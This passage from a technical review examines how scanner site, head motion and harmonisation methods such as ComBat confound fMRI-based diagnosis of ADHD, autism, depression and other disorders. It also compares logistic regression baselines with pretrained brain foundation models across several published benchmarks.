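Movement in the scanner changes the signal in many voxels at once, which alters the correlations between parcels. The travelling-volunteer model has no separate term for movement, so it attributes the effect to individual differences if a person is always restless, and to run-to-run change if they are restless on only one day.

Yamashita and colleagues subtracted signals that tracked head movement, discarded volumes with more than half a millimetre of movement, and got consistent results under stricter limits. In *Comprehensive evaluation of pipelines for classification of psychiatric disorders*, Takahara, Kashiwagi and colleagues applied the same threshold to a larger set of depression scans and found no significant difference between patients and controls in the share of volumes removed. Large movements are therefore unlikely to explain their classification results, although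 smaller ones could differ between the groups. The risk of confounding by movement is greater in ADHD, where restlessness is a symptom.

If patients move more than controls at every hospital, a classifier that relies on motion will also succeed at a new hospital, which makes this shortcut difficult to detect. The same is true of medication or any other difference between patients and controls that is present at every hospital.

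Researchers often estimate the average effect of age, sex and motion on each connection and subtract it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks*, prove that this can create a false disease effect when one shared correction serves all sites. For motion, the error in the patient–control difference at a site is

(effect of motion at that site − shared estimate) × (patients' average motion − controls' average motion).

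Suppose one unit of motion raises a connection's measured strength by 0.10 at one hospital, but the estimate shared across hospitals is 0.06. If patients there move half a unit more than controls, the correction leaves a false difference of 0.02, about the size of the typical depression effect in the travelling-volunteer study. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the effects separately at each training site, and accuracy at unseen sites dropped when they returned to a shared correction. For a new hospital, they had to use a weighted average of the training sites' estimates, which reduces the error but does not eliminate it.

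### Identifying the hospital from a network's embeddings

A classifier can detect a scanner effect of 0.026 per connection, even though the combined variation between people and runs is about 0.17, because the effect shifts everyone scanned on that machine in the same way across thousands of connections. Even if the 71,631 connections carried only as much information as 500 independent ones, an ideal classifier could tell two typical scanners apart about 99% of the time.

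Tao and colleagues tested how much information two foundation models, BrainLM and SwiFT, retain about where a person was scanned. BrainLM was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of the signals from 424 brain parcels, and SwiFT to recognize which pieces of scan belong together. They reduced each person's embedding to 20 numbers and trained probes to predict site or diagnosis. They did the same with ordinary connectivity matrices. The table shows the accuracy of one of their linear probes.

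| Dataset | Input | Site | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD-200 | Connectivity | 70% | 66% |
| ADHD-200 | BrainLM | 94% | 67% |
| ADHD-200 | SwiFT | 89% | 71% |
| ABIDE I (autism) | Connectivity | 61% | 65% |
| ABIDE I (autism) | BrainLM | 71% | 53% |
| ABIDE I (autism) | SwiFT | 88% | 48% |
| FBIRN (schizophrenia) | Connectivity | 32% | 72% |
| FBIRN (schizophrenia) | BrainLM | 57% | 48% |
| FBIRN (schizophrenia) | SwiFT | 49% | 65% |

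In ADHD-200, BrainLM scores 94% for site and 67% for diagnosis. Always guessing the largest of the nine sites would be right 28% of the time, and calling everyone healthy would be right 64% of the time, because 488 of the 760 people are controls. BrainLM is therefore better than these baselines by 66 percentage points for site and about 3 for diagnosis.

The diagnostic score may not reflect ADHD at all. Pittsburgh and Washington University supplied only controls, while patients outnumber controls at New York University and in the second of three Peking groups. A rule that labels everyone in the last two a patient and everyone else healthy is right for 67% of the sample, the same as BrainLM. A probe that can identify the site almost perfectly could apply this rule. SwiFT scored slightly higher, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

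In FBIRN, by contrast, the sites used a standardised protocol and recruited patients and controls in nearly equal proportions, so site gives almost no information about diagnosis. The plain connectivity matrices were the best predictors of diagnosis and the worst predictors of site. Site was easier to predict from BrainLM's embeddings, but the probe using those embeddings predicted schizophrenia no better than chance.

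Tao and colleagues also measured how strongly the data grouped by site and by diagnosis, using pseudo-F, a statistic that compares distances between groups with distances within them. In FBIRN, connectivity scored 1.7 for site and 12.5 for diagnosis, while BrainLM scored 717 for site and 0.15 for diagnosis. Much of the 717 may come from one hospital that used a General Electric scanner with a different way of collecting the image, and whose embeddings lay far from the rest. The probe identified the correct site only 57% of the time, so the other hospitals were evidently much harder to tell apart.

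The results don't fully separate the effects of the scanner from those of recruitment, since different people attended each site. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the clusters, so they are not the main cause. The three Peking groups were scanned on the same scanner with the same settings, yet the third formed the most distinct cluster of the three, so something other than the equipment must have differed.

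### A perfect score without any disease signal

To show how a classifier can use this information, Tao and colleagues deliberately confounded site with diagnosis. They trained a probe on SwiFT embeddings to separate patients from controls, using only the controls from the first Peking group and only the ADHD patients from the Kennedy Krieger Institute (KKI) in Baltimore.

| People included | Task | Accuracy |
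|---|---|---|
| Peking controls and KKI patients | Diagnosis | 100% |
| Peking patients and KKI controls | Diagnosis | 100% |
| Controls from both sites | Site | 100% |
| Patients from both sites | Site | 100% |
| Everyone from Peking | Diagnosis | 77% |
| Everyone from KKI | Diagnosis | 72% |
| Everyone from both sites | Diagnosis | 61% |

In the first row, the probe can separate patients from controls by labeling every KKI scan a patient and every Peking scan a control. In the second row, it can do so equally well with the labels reversed. If the researchers had tested the first probe on KKI's controls, it would almost certainly have labeled them patients. An ordinary held-out test would not have exposed the problem, because the test set has the same confounding as the training set.

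When both sites supplied both groups, the probe could no longer use this rule, and its accuracy dropped sharply. Even the 77% and 72% are unimpressive, because nearly three-quarters of the people at each site are controls. BrainLM also reached 100% in both confounded pairings, as did both models in FBIRN. In ABIDE, the lowest confounded score was 97%.

A team that adds public scans of healthy people to a clinical sample can gradually and unintentionally end up with all its patients from one hospital and all its controls from another. ADHD-200 partly has this problem, because two of its sites contributed only controls.

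### Testing at unseen hospitals

In leave-one-site-out testing, each hospital in turn serves as the test set. Everyone in the test set has the same site, so site alone cannot separate patients from controls, and a classifier that has learned only a site shortcut should get an AUC of about 0.5. Calculating the AUC within each hospital and then averaging is best, because pooling predictions from several hospitals first can let differences between the hospitals affect the score again. Hospitals with only controls cannot provide an AUC.

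In *Rhamba*, Pandey, Doodipala and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network of the same name on ABIDE, then trained it to recognise ADHD. They compared easy and strict tests on ADHD-200. When the training and test sets both included people from every site, two representative versions of the network had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.71.

In the strict test, each of five sites was held out in turn, and 21 versions of the network were trained each time. Accuracy averaged 93.1% on the training set, 56.7% on the validation set and 47.5% at the held-out sites. Two existing networks, SwiFT and NeuroSTORM, also fell to chance or below.

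| Network | AUC, sites mixed | AUC, unseen sites |
|---|---|---|
| SwiFT | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| NeuroSTORM (three versions) | 0.65–0.68 | 0.48–0.51 |

Rhamba's performance fell 36 points between training and validation, then another 9 points at a new hospital. Pandey and colleagues' description suggests that the validation set came from the same sites as the training set. If so, the 36-point drop is ordinary overfitting, and the change of hospital accounts for the other 9 points.

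Poor image alignment may also have contributed. Pandey and colleagues measured how well each brain overlapped the standard template, on a scale from 0 to 1. They excluded pretraining scans that scored below 0.85 but kept all the ADHD-200 scans, which averaged only 0.62. Misalignment that varies between hospitals would add to the site effect and make a pattern learned at one hospital harder to apply at another.

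Results on other datasets are less discouraging. Wang and colleagues ran leave-one-site-out tests on 19 models, including their own. The average AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.66 for autism in ABIDE, from 0.54 to 0.66 for depression in a large Chinese collection, and from 0.55 to 0.75 for ADHD in the American ABCD study, which recruited children of similar age and coordinated its scanning. The near-chance results on ADHD-200 therefore don't prove that ADHD can't be detected at a new site.

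Their best model reached 0.92 for depression on data from the older Japanese project, far above the 0.75 that Yamashita and colleagues obtained using data from the same project. The reason for the difference is unclear, and the models' scores varied greatly from one held-out group to another, so the 0.92 needs confirmation.

### The ENIGMA depression benchmark

The largest tests of this kind use structural MRI. In *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2024) combined data from 2,288 people with depression and 3,077 controls, drawn from 30 cohorts in ENIGMA, an international brain-imaging consortium. They trained several relatively simple classifiers on measures such as cortical thickness and the volume of deeper brain structures.

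The best balanced accuracy was about 62% when every fold included data from every cohort. Performance was close to chance when the researchers kept each cohort in a single fold, so that the classifiers were tested only on sites absent from their training data.

The cohort sizes suggest why. Four cohorts contained only patients, and the largest had 919 controls and 310 patients. By the published counts, a rule that ignored the brain and labelled people depressed if patients outnumbered controls in their cohort would have a balanced accuracy of 66%, higher than that of any classifier. A classifier could also use differences in recruitment. One of the patient-only cohorts had an average age of 73, compared with 40 in the whole sample, so signs of ageing could help identify depression.

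Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, repeated the comparison with 7,012 people, finer measurements of the cortex and a deep network called DenseNet. With sites mixed, DenseNet had a balanced accuracy of 58%, compared with 55% for a linear SVM. At unseen sites, DenseNet scored 51% and the SVM 53%. DenseNet did better only when it could have used site information.

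Neither study rules out brain differences in depression, and fMRI may contain information that anatomical scans do not. But with thousands of participants, sampling error cannot explain the low scores at unseen sites.

### How ComBat adjusts for site

Harmonisation tries to remove site effects from the data before classification. The most common method, ComBat, came from genetics. For person *j* at site *i*, it models feature *v* as

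y_ijv = α_v + x_ijᵀβ_v + γ_iv + δ_iv ε_ijv.

Here α_v is the overall average and x_ij lists characteristics whose effects the researcher wants to keep, such as age and sex. The term γ_iv is the site's shift in the average, δ_iv is its effect on the spread, and ε_ijv is the person's remaining deviation. ComBat estimates these quantities and calculates the adjusted value

y*_ijv = (y_ijv − α̂_v − x_ijᵀβ̂_v − γ̂_iv) / δ̂_iv + α̂_v + x_ijᵀβ̂_v.

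Estimates for any single feature would be unreliable at a site with few people, so ComBat pulls each estimate towards the site's typical value across all features.

In the ENIGMA benchmark, balanced accuracy with sites mixed fell from about 62% to about 52% after ComBat was applied, although Belov and colleagues had expected it to improve classification.

Tao and colleagues applied ComBat to their embeddings and connectivity matrices. The table gives the accuracy of site prediction in ADHD-200.

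| Input | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Non-linear probe, before | Non-linear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 70% | 21% | 69% | 35% |
| BrainLM | 94% | 29% | 90% | 64% |
| SwiFT | 89% | 25% | 85% | 52% |

After ComBat, the linear probes did no better than always predicting the largest site. The non-linear probe still identified the site in most cases from the embeddings. ComBat matches the average and spread of each feature separately across sites, but sites can also differ in how features vary together, and a non-linear classifier can use these differences. A deep network could too, so a linear probe's failure to identify the site is not enough to show that harmonisation has worked.

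Tao and colleagues also predicted the strength of slow activity in each brain region from the embeddings. In ABIDE, BrainLM's embeddings explained 80% of the variation between people before ComBat and 51% after. In FBIRN, the figure dropped from 48% to 5%. Much of the apparent information about regional brain activity was therefore tied to site.

### When harmonisation removes the disease effect

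ComBat cannot distinguish scanner effects from other causes of a difference between two hospitals' averages. Suppose a disease raises the strength of one connection by an amount *D*, the scanners are identical, and 80% of the people at hospital A are patients but only 20% at hospital B. The average at A will be 0.6*D* higher because of the disease alone. If the researcher leaves diagnosis out of the model, ComBat subtracts this difference as a site effect.

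| Group | Before | After subtracting each site's average |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at A | D | 0.2D |
| Controls at A | 0 | −0.8D |
| Patients at B | D | 0.8D |
| Controls at B | 0 | −0.2D |

With equal numbers of people at each hospital, the overall difference between patients and controls shrinks from *D* to 0.64*D*. The difference would vanish if A had only patients and B only controls. If both hospitals had the same proportion of patients, it would not change. That agrees with FBIRN, where ComBat cut the linear probe's accuracy at identifying the site from connectivity from 32% to 10% and left its diagnostic accuracy at 72%.

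The same calculation helps explain why accuracy in the ENIGMA benchmark fell from 62% to 52%. Given the number of patients and controls in each cohort, subtracting site averages would shrink a true disease difference by about 15%. In a simple model with normally distributed scores, that would reduce accuracy only from 62% to about 60%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore probably came from a site shortcut, as the near-chance scores at unseen sites also suggest.

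Takahara and colleagues found a similar decline in fMRI. They built 360 classification pipelines for depression from every combination of six atlases, four measures of connectivity, five classifiers and three ways of handling site differences. Pipelines with ComBat scored significantly lower in cross-validation than those with no correction. The researchers suspect that an imbalance between patients and controls caused this. One of their four training hospitals had 101 controls and no patients, and another had 169 controls and 17 patients. In such data, ComBat could lower the score by removing site differences that the classifier used as a shortcut, or by removing real disease signal.

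They also tested a correction that estimates each site's measurement effect from healthy volunteers who travelled to every site, and subtracts only that effect. Because the same people were scanned everywhere, the number of patients at a hospital cannot distort the estimate. Any difference that remains between hospitals reflects recruitment or chance. But the method works only for hospitals that the volunteers visited, and it did not perform significantly better than no correction. The lack of improvement is plausible if scanner effects are already small in the output of a good classifier, as Yamashita and colleagues found.

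### How harmonisation can leak test data

If a researcher runs ComBat on the whole dataset before splitting it, the test scans help determine the correction. Experiments by Ubaida, Rosenblatt and their colleagues showed that this leak is usually small when the ComBat model doesn't include diagnosis.

Adding diagnosis to x_ij can make the leak much worse, although it is meant to protect the disease effect. Suppose a hospital in the test set supplied only patients. ComBat then moves that hospital's average for every feature close to the estimated patient average, and moves a control-only hospital's average towards the control average. In a small sample, those estimates contain chance differences across tens of thousands of features. A classifier could use these differences to recognise the test patients even if the disease had no effect on the brain. Takahara and colleagues left diagnosis out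 for this reason.

The safe procedure is to estimate α and β only on people in the training set. A hospital outside the training set has no estimates of γ and δ, so the researcher must either leave its scans uncorrected, as Takahara and colleagues did, or first collect a batch of scans there, which a clinic won't have when it wants a prediction for its first patient.

### Should researchers pool hospitals?

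Tao and colleagues point out that adding a second site sometimes lowered accuracy. They compared single sites with pairs of sites in three datasets, using both foundation models. In three of the six comparisons, the pair scored lower than either site alone, and in the other three it scored between them. This may be because they kept only the 20 directions with the most variation, and some of those may reflect differences between the two sites when their data are combined.

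This is weak evidence against pooling. In ADHD-200, SwiFT's percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 51 with a separate probe for each site and 31 with a shared probe. BrainLM's correspond to 35 with separate probes and 36 with a shared one. With only two sites, a classifier also has little chance to learn which differences are specific to one hospital and which recur across hospitals.

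The travelling-volunteer figures suggest that pooling adds little random noise. Scanner and protocol effects add only about 3% to the variance that a typical connection already shows between people and runs. Expanding a study from 40 people at one hospital to 400 at ten improves precision much more than equipment differences reduce it, provided that each hospital scans patients and controls in similar proportions.

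Training on several sites has also produced classifiers that work at new sites. The ten best pipelines in Takahara and colleagues' comparison had an average AUC of 0.77 in cross-validation on four Japanese hospitals and 0.74 on four others that used different protocols. The second figure is slightly inflated because the researchers considered results from those other hospitals when choosing the ten. In the international autism challenge, accuracy rose as the organisers added training data from more sites.

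The failures occur mostly in collections where site predicts diagnosis, and pooling more hospitals of that kind would only give a network more site differences to use. Yamashita and colleagues avoided much of the problem by matching patients and controls on site, age and sex wherever they could. With existing data, researchers can sometimes drop the worst sites. Dropping Pittsburgh and Washington University from the ADHD-200 sample would remove 148 controls but no patients, and would lower the balanced accuracy of the site-only rule described earlier from 64% to 59%.

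## Benchmarks of simple, deep and pretrained models

Deep networks take longer to train than linear classifiers and are harder to interpret, so they are worth using only if they classify new people more accurately. Several benchmarks have compared the two on the same data, and recent ones include foundation models.

### Logistic regression against specialised networks

Popov and colleagues compared eight models that use the scan's time series with four that use connectivity matrices. The four were logistic regression, with the default settings of a standard software package, and three specialised networks. BrainNetCNN passes row- and column-shaped filters over the matrix. The Brain Network Transformer learns how much each parcel's connections should influence the others. FBNetGen learns its own measure of connectivity from the time series and uses it alongside the ordinary correlations.

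The clinical data came from three schizophrenia datasets (157, 311 and 589 people), one autism dataset (869) and two Alzheimer's datasets (499 and 823). The researchers also classified sex in 833 people from the Human Connectome Project (HCP), which scanned healthy young adults, and in 35,852 people from UK Biobank, a British health study. They used five-fold cross-validation, split the data by subject, and trained each model ten times per fold.

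Logistic regression performed about as well as the specialised networks on most tasks, and sometimes better. On the six clinical datasets, BrainNetCNN took 146 to 170 times as long to train as logistic regression, and the Brain Network Transformer took 52 to 95 times as long. Logistic regression was clearly worse only at classifying UK Biobank participants into 20 combinations of sex and age. Each model's 50 test scores per dataset came from only five test folds, so small differences between models are less certain than they would be with 50 independent scores.

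Both kinds of model could have relied on site effects in these tests, because the folds mixed people from different hospitals. Popov and colleagues therefore also trained models on one schizophrenia or Alzheimer's dataset and tested them on another. The simple models remained competitive, although some complex ones generalised better.

### A network that ignores the order of time points

Among the models that take in time series, the simplest was meanMLP, which Popov and colleagues designed as a baseline. Let *x_t* be the list of parcel values at time *t* in a scan with *T* time points. The network calculates

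a_t = ReLU(LayerNorm(W₀x_t + b₀)),

h_t = W₁a_t + b₁,

h̄ = (1/T) Σ_t h_t.

The matrices W₀ and W₁ and the lists b₀ and b₁ contain the adjustable weights, which are the same at every time point. LayerNorm rescales the values at each time point to a common average and spread, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. h_t contains one score for "patient" and one for "control". The network averages these scores over the scan and converts the averages h̄ into probabilities. During training it also randomly sets some values in a_t to zero, a form of regularisation called dropout.

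Averaging over time can preserve information about connectivity, because a correlation is itself an average over time. If each parcel's signal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between parcels *i* and *j* is the average of x_i(t)x_j(t). The network's nonlinear steps allow its output to depend on which parcels are active together, even though it doesn't calculate these products. A purely linear version would give everyone the same output, because every parcel's mean is 0.

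Popov and colleagues chose meanMLP's settings using about 1,200 UK Biobank participants, whom they then left out of the comparisons. On the clinical datasets, meanMLP matched or beat most of the more complex time-series models. Two large networks, BolT and SwiFT, did better than meanMLP on HCP, and BolT also did better on UK Biobank. The researchers suggest that these networks benefit from more data. That is plausible for UK Biobank, but the number of people can't fully explain the HCP result, because the HCP sample had fewer people than the autism dataset. The HCP scans were also about four times as long, and the task was to classify sex, so these differences may have contributed.

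### Training on scans with the time points shuffled

Many networks for fMRI use the order of time points because their designers expect it to contain information about disease. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the scan one time point at a time and carries information forward. A Transformer compares time points with one another and receives a code for each one's position.

Popov and colleagues first checked that such networks can detect order by reversing half of the HCP scans in time and training models to tell which ones were reversed. The LSTM and the Transformer could do so to some extent, but meanMLP couldn't, because its output is the same when a scan is reversed.

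The researchers then trained the same models to classify sex, reshuffling the time points of every training scan on each pass through the data. They left the validation and test scans in their original order. Shuffling made no difference to meanMLP, slightly lowered the LSTM's performance on all but one dataset, and often improved the Transformer's. Popov and colleagues think shuffling reduced overfitting by acting as data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data.

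A network designed to model brain dynamics, meaning how activity unfolds over time, may reach high accuracy from patterns that would remain if the data were shuffled in time. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network has learned dynamics. To support that claim, researchers need to show that accuracy falls when they destroy the temporal order.

The shuffling test has limits. It involved predicting sex, not diagnosing disease, although meanMLP's results on the clinical datasets show that time order isn't necessary for competitive accuracy there either. Time order may also contain diagnostic information that current networks cannot extract from a few hundred scans. Retraining on shuffled scans shows how well a network can do without time order, but not whether the network trained on ordinary scans was using it.

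### Pretrained models on four diagnoses

Pretraining is a form of transfer learning: researchers train a network on one task and reuse what it has learned for another. They can either freeze the network and train a probe on it, or fine-tune the network by continuing to train its weights on the new task. With few patients, a probe is less able to overfit than a fully fine-tuned network, but it can only use information that pretraining kept.

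*Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (Lane, Tripathy and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRAINMARKS, a public benchmark for comparing such models fairly. It covers six earlier foundation models and the researchers' own, CortexMAE. They pretrained CortexMAE on 2,058 hours of fMRI from 980 HCP participants, hiding 90% of each 16-second clip and training the network to fill in the hidden part. CortexMAE has three versions, which take as input either parcels, the voxels of the cortex, or a flat map of the brain's unfolded surface.

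For each diagnosis, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on the frozen embeddings and averaged its balanced accuracy over 100 random train-test splits. The baseline used the same kind of classifier on 400-parcel connectivity matrices. They also added Omni-fMRI, a newer model, to the comparison.

| Input to the classifier | Autism (826 people) | ADHD (430) | Alzheimer's (410) | Parkinson's (662) |
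|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity matrix | 59.8% | 57.0% | 58.6% | 58.0% |
| BrainLM | 48.5% | 60.2% | 55.5% | 52.7% |
| Brain-JEPA | 52.6% | 59.1% | 62.1% | 56.8% |
| BrainHarmonix-F | 50.4% | 59.9% | 51.6% | 56.3% |
| Brain-Semantoks | 57.3% | 59.7% | 57.2% | 55.1% |
| SwiFT | 53.7% | 59.2% | 60.7% | 55.8% |
| NeuroSTORM | 53.5% | 61.1% | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Omni-fMRI | 54.0% | 60.2% | 70.7% | 56.9% |
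| CortexMAE, parcels | 62.0% | 56.8% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| CortexMAE, voxels | 60.4% | 58.8% | 64.3% | 59.1% |
| CortexMAE, flat map | 61.4% | 59.2% | 62.4% | 58.8% |

All six earlier models scored below the baseline for autism and Parkinson's disease, and above it for ADHD. The voxel and flat-map versions of CortexMAE beat the baseline on all four diagnoses, but only by about 2 percentage points on average. Lane and colleagues conclude that no model reliably outperforms connectivity. With 430 people, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, even when averaged over 100 splits. Comparisons between models tested on the same people are somewhat more precise.

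The random splits also mixed data from different hospitals. Embeddings can contain more site information than connectivity matrices, so a lead of 2 to 4 points for ADHD could come from a site shortcut. The Parkinson's task was unusually hard because it compared patients with people in the prodromal phase of the disease, not healthy people.

The largest leads were for Alzheimer's disease, where NeuroSTORM scored 8 points above the baseline and Omni-fMRI scored 12 above it. These models may be detecting anatomy instead of brain activity. Brain activity changes each voxel's brightness by only 1 to 2%, and most of the remaining brightness reflects tissue type. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, which changes this static part of the image.

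Researchers can remove the static image by rescaling each voxel's signal to an average of zero. The original NeuroSTORM, Brain-JEPA and SwiFT studies did not include this step. When Lane and colleagues rescaled the scans, the Alzheimer's score fell from 66.8% to 53.5% for NeuroSTORM, from 62.1% to 51.0% for Brain-JEPA and from 60.7% to 58.2% for SwiFT. Rescaled scans look unlike those used in pretraining, which could lower the scores by itself. But the same rescaling greatly improved the models' ability to recognise what people were doing in the scanner, so they could still process the rescaled scans. Omni-fMRI's score also came from scans without this rescaling.

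The benchmark tested only frozen models, so fine-tuning might give better results. Lane and colleagues also did not clean the data separately for each model.

### Recognising what a person is doing or seeing

Pretrained models had a much clearer advantage when the task was to identify a person's mental state from a 16-second clip. In one test, the probe had to recognise which of 21 conditions a person was in, such as listening to a story or tapping their fingers. In another, it had to identify which of 24 kinds of object the person was looking at, such as a zebra or a pizza. The test clips came from people who were not in the training set.

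| Input to the probe | Activity (21 classes) | Object seen (24 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| None: always choose the commonest class | 17% | 7% |
| Connectivity matrix | 82.4% | 7.4% |
| BrainHarmonix-F, the best of the six earlier models | 94.4% | 23.8% |
| Network pretrained on ordinary videos | 95.8% | 24.3% |
| CortexMAE, flat map | 98.9% | 31.0% |

Connectivity is a weak baseline here because a correlation calculated from 16 time points is very noisy and discards information about which regions were most active. Attaching the probe at different depths of CortexMAE gives better evidence that pretraining helped. The probe identified objects with 15% accuracy before the main layers had processed the input, and 31% after all of them had.

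Lane and colleagues gave flat maps of fMRI data, as video frames, to the network pretrained only on ordinary videos, and it outperformed all six earlier fMRI models. A general ability to model patterns across space and time may therefore account for much of the benefit of fMRI pretraining. Starting CortexMAE from the video network's weights made pretraining faster but did not improve the final results.

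Mental-state tasks also have far more labelled examples. The training sets contained about 19,000 clips for activities and 33,000 for objects, compared with 301 people for ADHD. The clips are not independent, and those for objects came from only six people, with a single person in the test set. But unlike a diagnosis, a condition such as finger tapping changes during a person's scan, so the network can learn to separate it from that person's stable features.

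### Kernel ridge regression and cognitive scores

Researchers have also tested pretrained models on behavioural scores such as memory or intelligence. The usual baseline is kernel ridge regression, which predicts a new person's score from their similarity to people with known scores. A function called a kernel, K, measures the similarity between two connectivity matrices, for example by correlating them. For a new person *x* and training people x₁ to x_n, the prediction is

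ŷ(x) = Σ_i α_i K(x, x_i), with α = (K + λI)⁻¹y.

In the second formula, K holds the similarity between each pair of people in the training set, *y* lists their scores, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 20 people, the method calculates only 20 values of α, even if each person's matrix has 79,800 correlations. If each entry in K is a sum of products, the method is the same as linear regression with a weight penalty.

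Suppose one training person scores 1 point above average and another scores 1 point below, and their similarity to each other is 0.5. A new person has a similarity of 0.8 to the high scorer and 0.4 to the low scorer. Without a penalty, the method predicts a score 0.8 above average. With a penalty of λ = 1, it predicts 0.27 above average, because two people are weak evidence.

*The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues, 2026) used this method to predict a general cognition score in 955 HCP participants from either a foundation model's embeddings or a connectivity matrix based on the same parcels. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

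| Foundation model | Embeddings | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, 111 million weights | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| BrainLM, 650 million weights | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Brain-JEPA | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| BrainMass | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The larger BrainLM also did worse than the smaller one on a second dataset, in which 876 people watched a film in the scanner. BrainMass came closest to its baseline, but its inputs are already connectivity matrices.

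Marraffini and colleagues attribute the gap to the pretraining task. A network trained to fill in hidden signal reduces its error most by reproducing the largest fluctuations, which often come from heartbeat, breathing and head movement. If the patterns related to cognition made up 1% of the signal's variance, a network could reproduce the other 99% without capturing them. This fits the earlier finding by Borovykh and colleagues that reliable differences between people lie in low-variance directions. The explanation is less complete for Brain-JEPA, which predicts embeddings of the hidden parts rather than the signal itself.

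Fine-tuning BrainLM to preserve selected connectivity patterns raised its performance to the baseline but not above it. A better-performing linear method finds the combinations of parcels that best preserve how groups of three parcels vary together, then calculates connectivity between those combinations. It outperformed ordinary connectivity in both datasets without any pretraining, so the data contained information that the pretrained networks did not extract.

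### BrainPFN and samples of 20 people or fewer

The best evidence that pretraining can help very small fMRI samples comes from BrainPFN, by Barbano and Wassermann. Wassermann also worked on the study by Marraffini and colleagues. Unlike the other foundation models, BrainPFN learns how to make predictions from a small set of labelled people. It trains on invented scores attached to about 7,700 real connectivity matrices from 300 public studies:

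1. Choose a group of people from the collection and a random function that gives similar scores to people with similar matrices.
2. Calculate everyone's score with that function and add random noise.
3. Show the network the matrices and scores of 200 people, and only the matrices of 100 others.
4. Adjust the network's weights to improve its predictions for those 100, then start again with new people and a new function.

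If the function's output has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of σ², the correlation between the output and the noisy score is 1/√(1 + σ²). Barbano and Wassermann set this correlation to 0.5, so the noise had three times the variance of the signal. The network trained on about five million invented tasks, after which its weights stay fixed. To predict a new person's score, a researcher gives the network that person's matrix along with the matrices and real scores of, for example, 20 other people.

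BrainPFN therefore learns how connectivity matrices typically differ and how cautiously to generalise from a few noisy examples, but nothing about which connections are associated with intelligence or illness.

Barbano and Wassermann tested it on four cohorts from the general population, and in all four its average predictions were significantly better than those of ridge regression with 20 or fewer labelled people. The table gives the correlations for young adults in HCP, including those for a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that uses no neural network and averages predictions over many plausible functions and noise levels.

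| Labelled people | 36 scores: BrainPFN | Gaussian process | Ridge | Cognition score: BrainPFN | Gaussian process | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.121 | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.201 | 0.168 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 0.155 | 0.142 | 0.136 | 0.376 | 0.355 | 0.340 |
| 200 | 0.182 | 0.180 | 0.184 | 0.424 | 0.427 | 0.435 |
| 800 | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.260 | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.552 |

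Ridge regression matched BrainPFN once samples reached around 200 people in both HCP cohorts. In the other two cohorts, which had fewer people, BrainPFN performed better at every sample size tested.

With 20 people, the Gaussian process achieved between a third and a half of BrainPFN's gain over ridge regression. Part of that gain therefore comes from handling uncertainty better, which does not require pretraining. The ridge baseline also used the same penalty at every sample size, although small samples usually need a stronger one.

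Barbano and Wassermann averaged only the scores that at least one model could predict with a correlation of 0.1 or more, which left 85 of about 114. Leaving out the hardest scores raises the averages. Because the filter used the models' own results, a score could also be kept because one model predicted it well by chance, and BrainPFN had two chances to do so because it was tested in two sizes. But BrainPFN beat ridge regression on nearly every remaining score with up to 100 labelled people, so a few scores kept by chance cannot explain its advantage.

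The predictions are still weak. A correlation of 0.081 explains less than 1% of the differences between people. If a diagnosis were as predictable as the cognition score, with a correlation of 0.20, accuracy would be about 58% for equal numbers of patients and controls, compared with 56% for ridge regression. Barbano and Wassermann did not test diagnoses and left clinical cohorts to future work. Diagnosis may be harder because patients can differ from one another in ways that the invented scores do not reproduce.

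### More scans or larger networks

Foundation models might simply need to be larger or to learn from more scans. In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the same method to pretrain networks with 2 million to 92 million weights on 2,585 to 63,401 recordings, drawn from more than 200 datasets. They then trained linear probes on 12 tasks, including predicting age, sex and several diagnoses.

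For the same amount of computation, adding recordings helped more than enlarging the network on eight of the twelve tasks. The results for the other four were unclear. Larger networks gained more from additional recordings than smaller ones did.

Lane and colleagues also found that CortexMAE improved slowly at filling in hidden signal as they added scans. The error was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.01, compared with about −0.1 in a study of language models. Doubling the data therefore cuts the error by 0.7%, compared with 7% for language models. Making the network larger stopped helping at about 37 million weights. In a preliminary test, pretraining on ten times as much data from UK Biobank gave worse results than pretraining on HCP, so the source of the scans can matter more than their number.

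Ye and colleagues used some of their tasks to choose a network with 10 million weights, then compared it with earlier foundation models on other datasets. In one of these, its age predictions correlated with actual age at 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the best earlier model. It did less well at diagnosis. It had the highest accuracy for ADHD, at 60%, but its accuracy for Alzheimer's disease was 67%, compared with 76% for BrainLM. The Alzheimer's sample had only 230 people, and the test sets included 40% of them.

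The comparison included no classifier trained directly on connectivity matrices, and a model can rank first among foundation models and still do no better than logistic regression. The comparison therefore cannot show whether scaling has overcome the problem that BRAINMARKS exposed. The same question arises for *CoFlu-Brain* (2026), whose newer model outperformed four released fMRI models on eight of nine tasks.

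### Transfer learning in structural MRI

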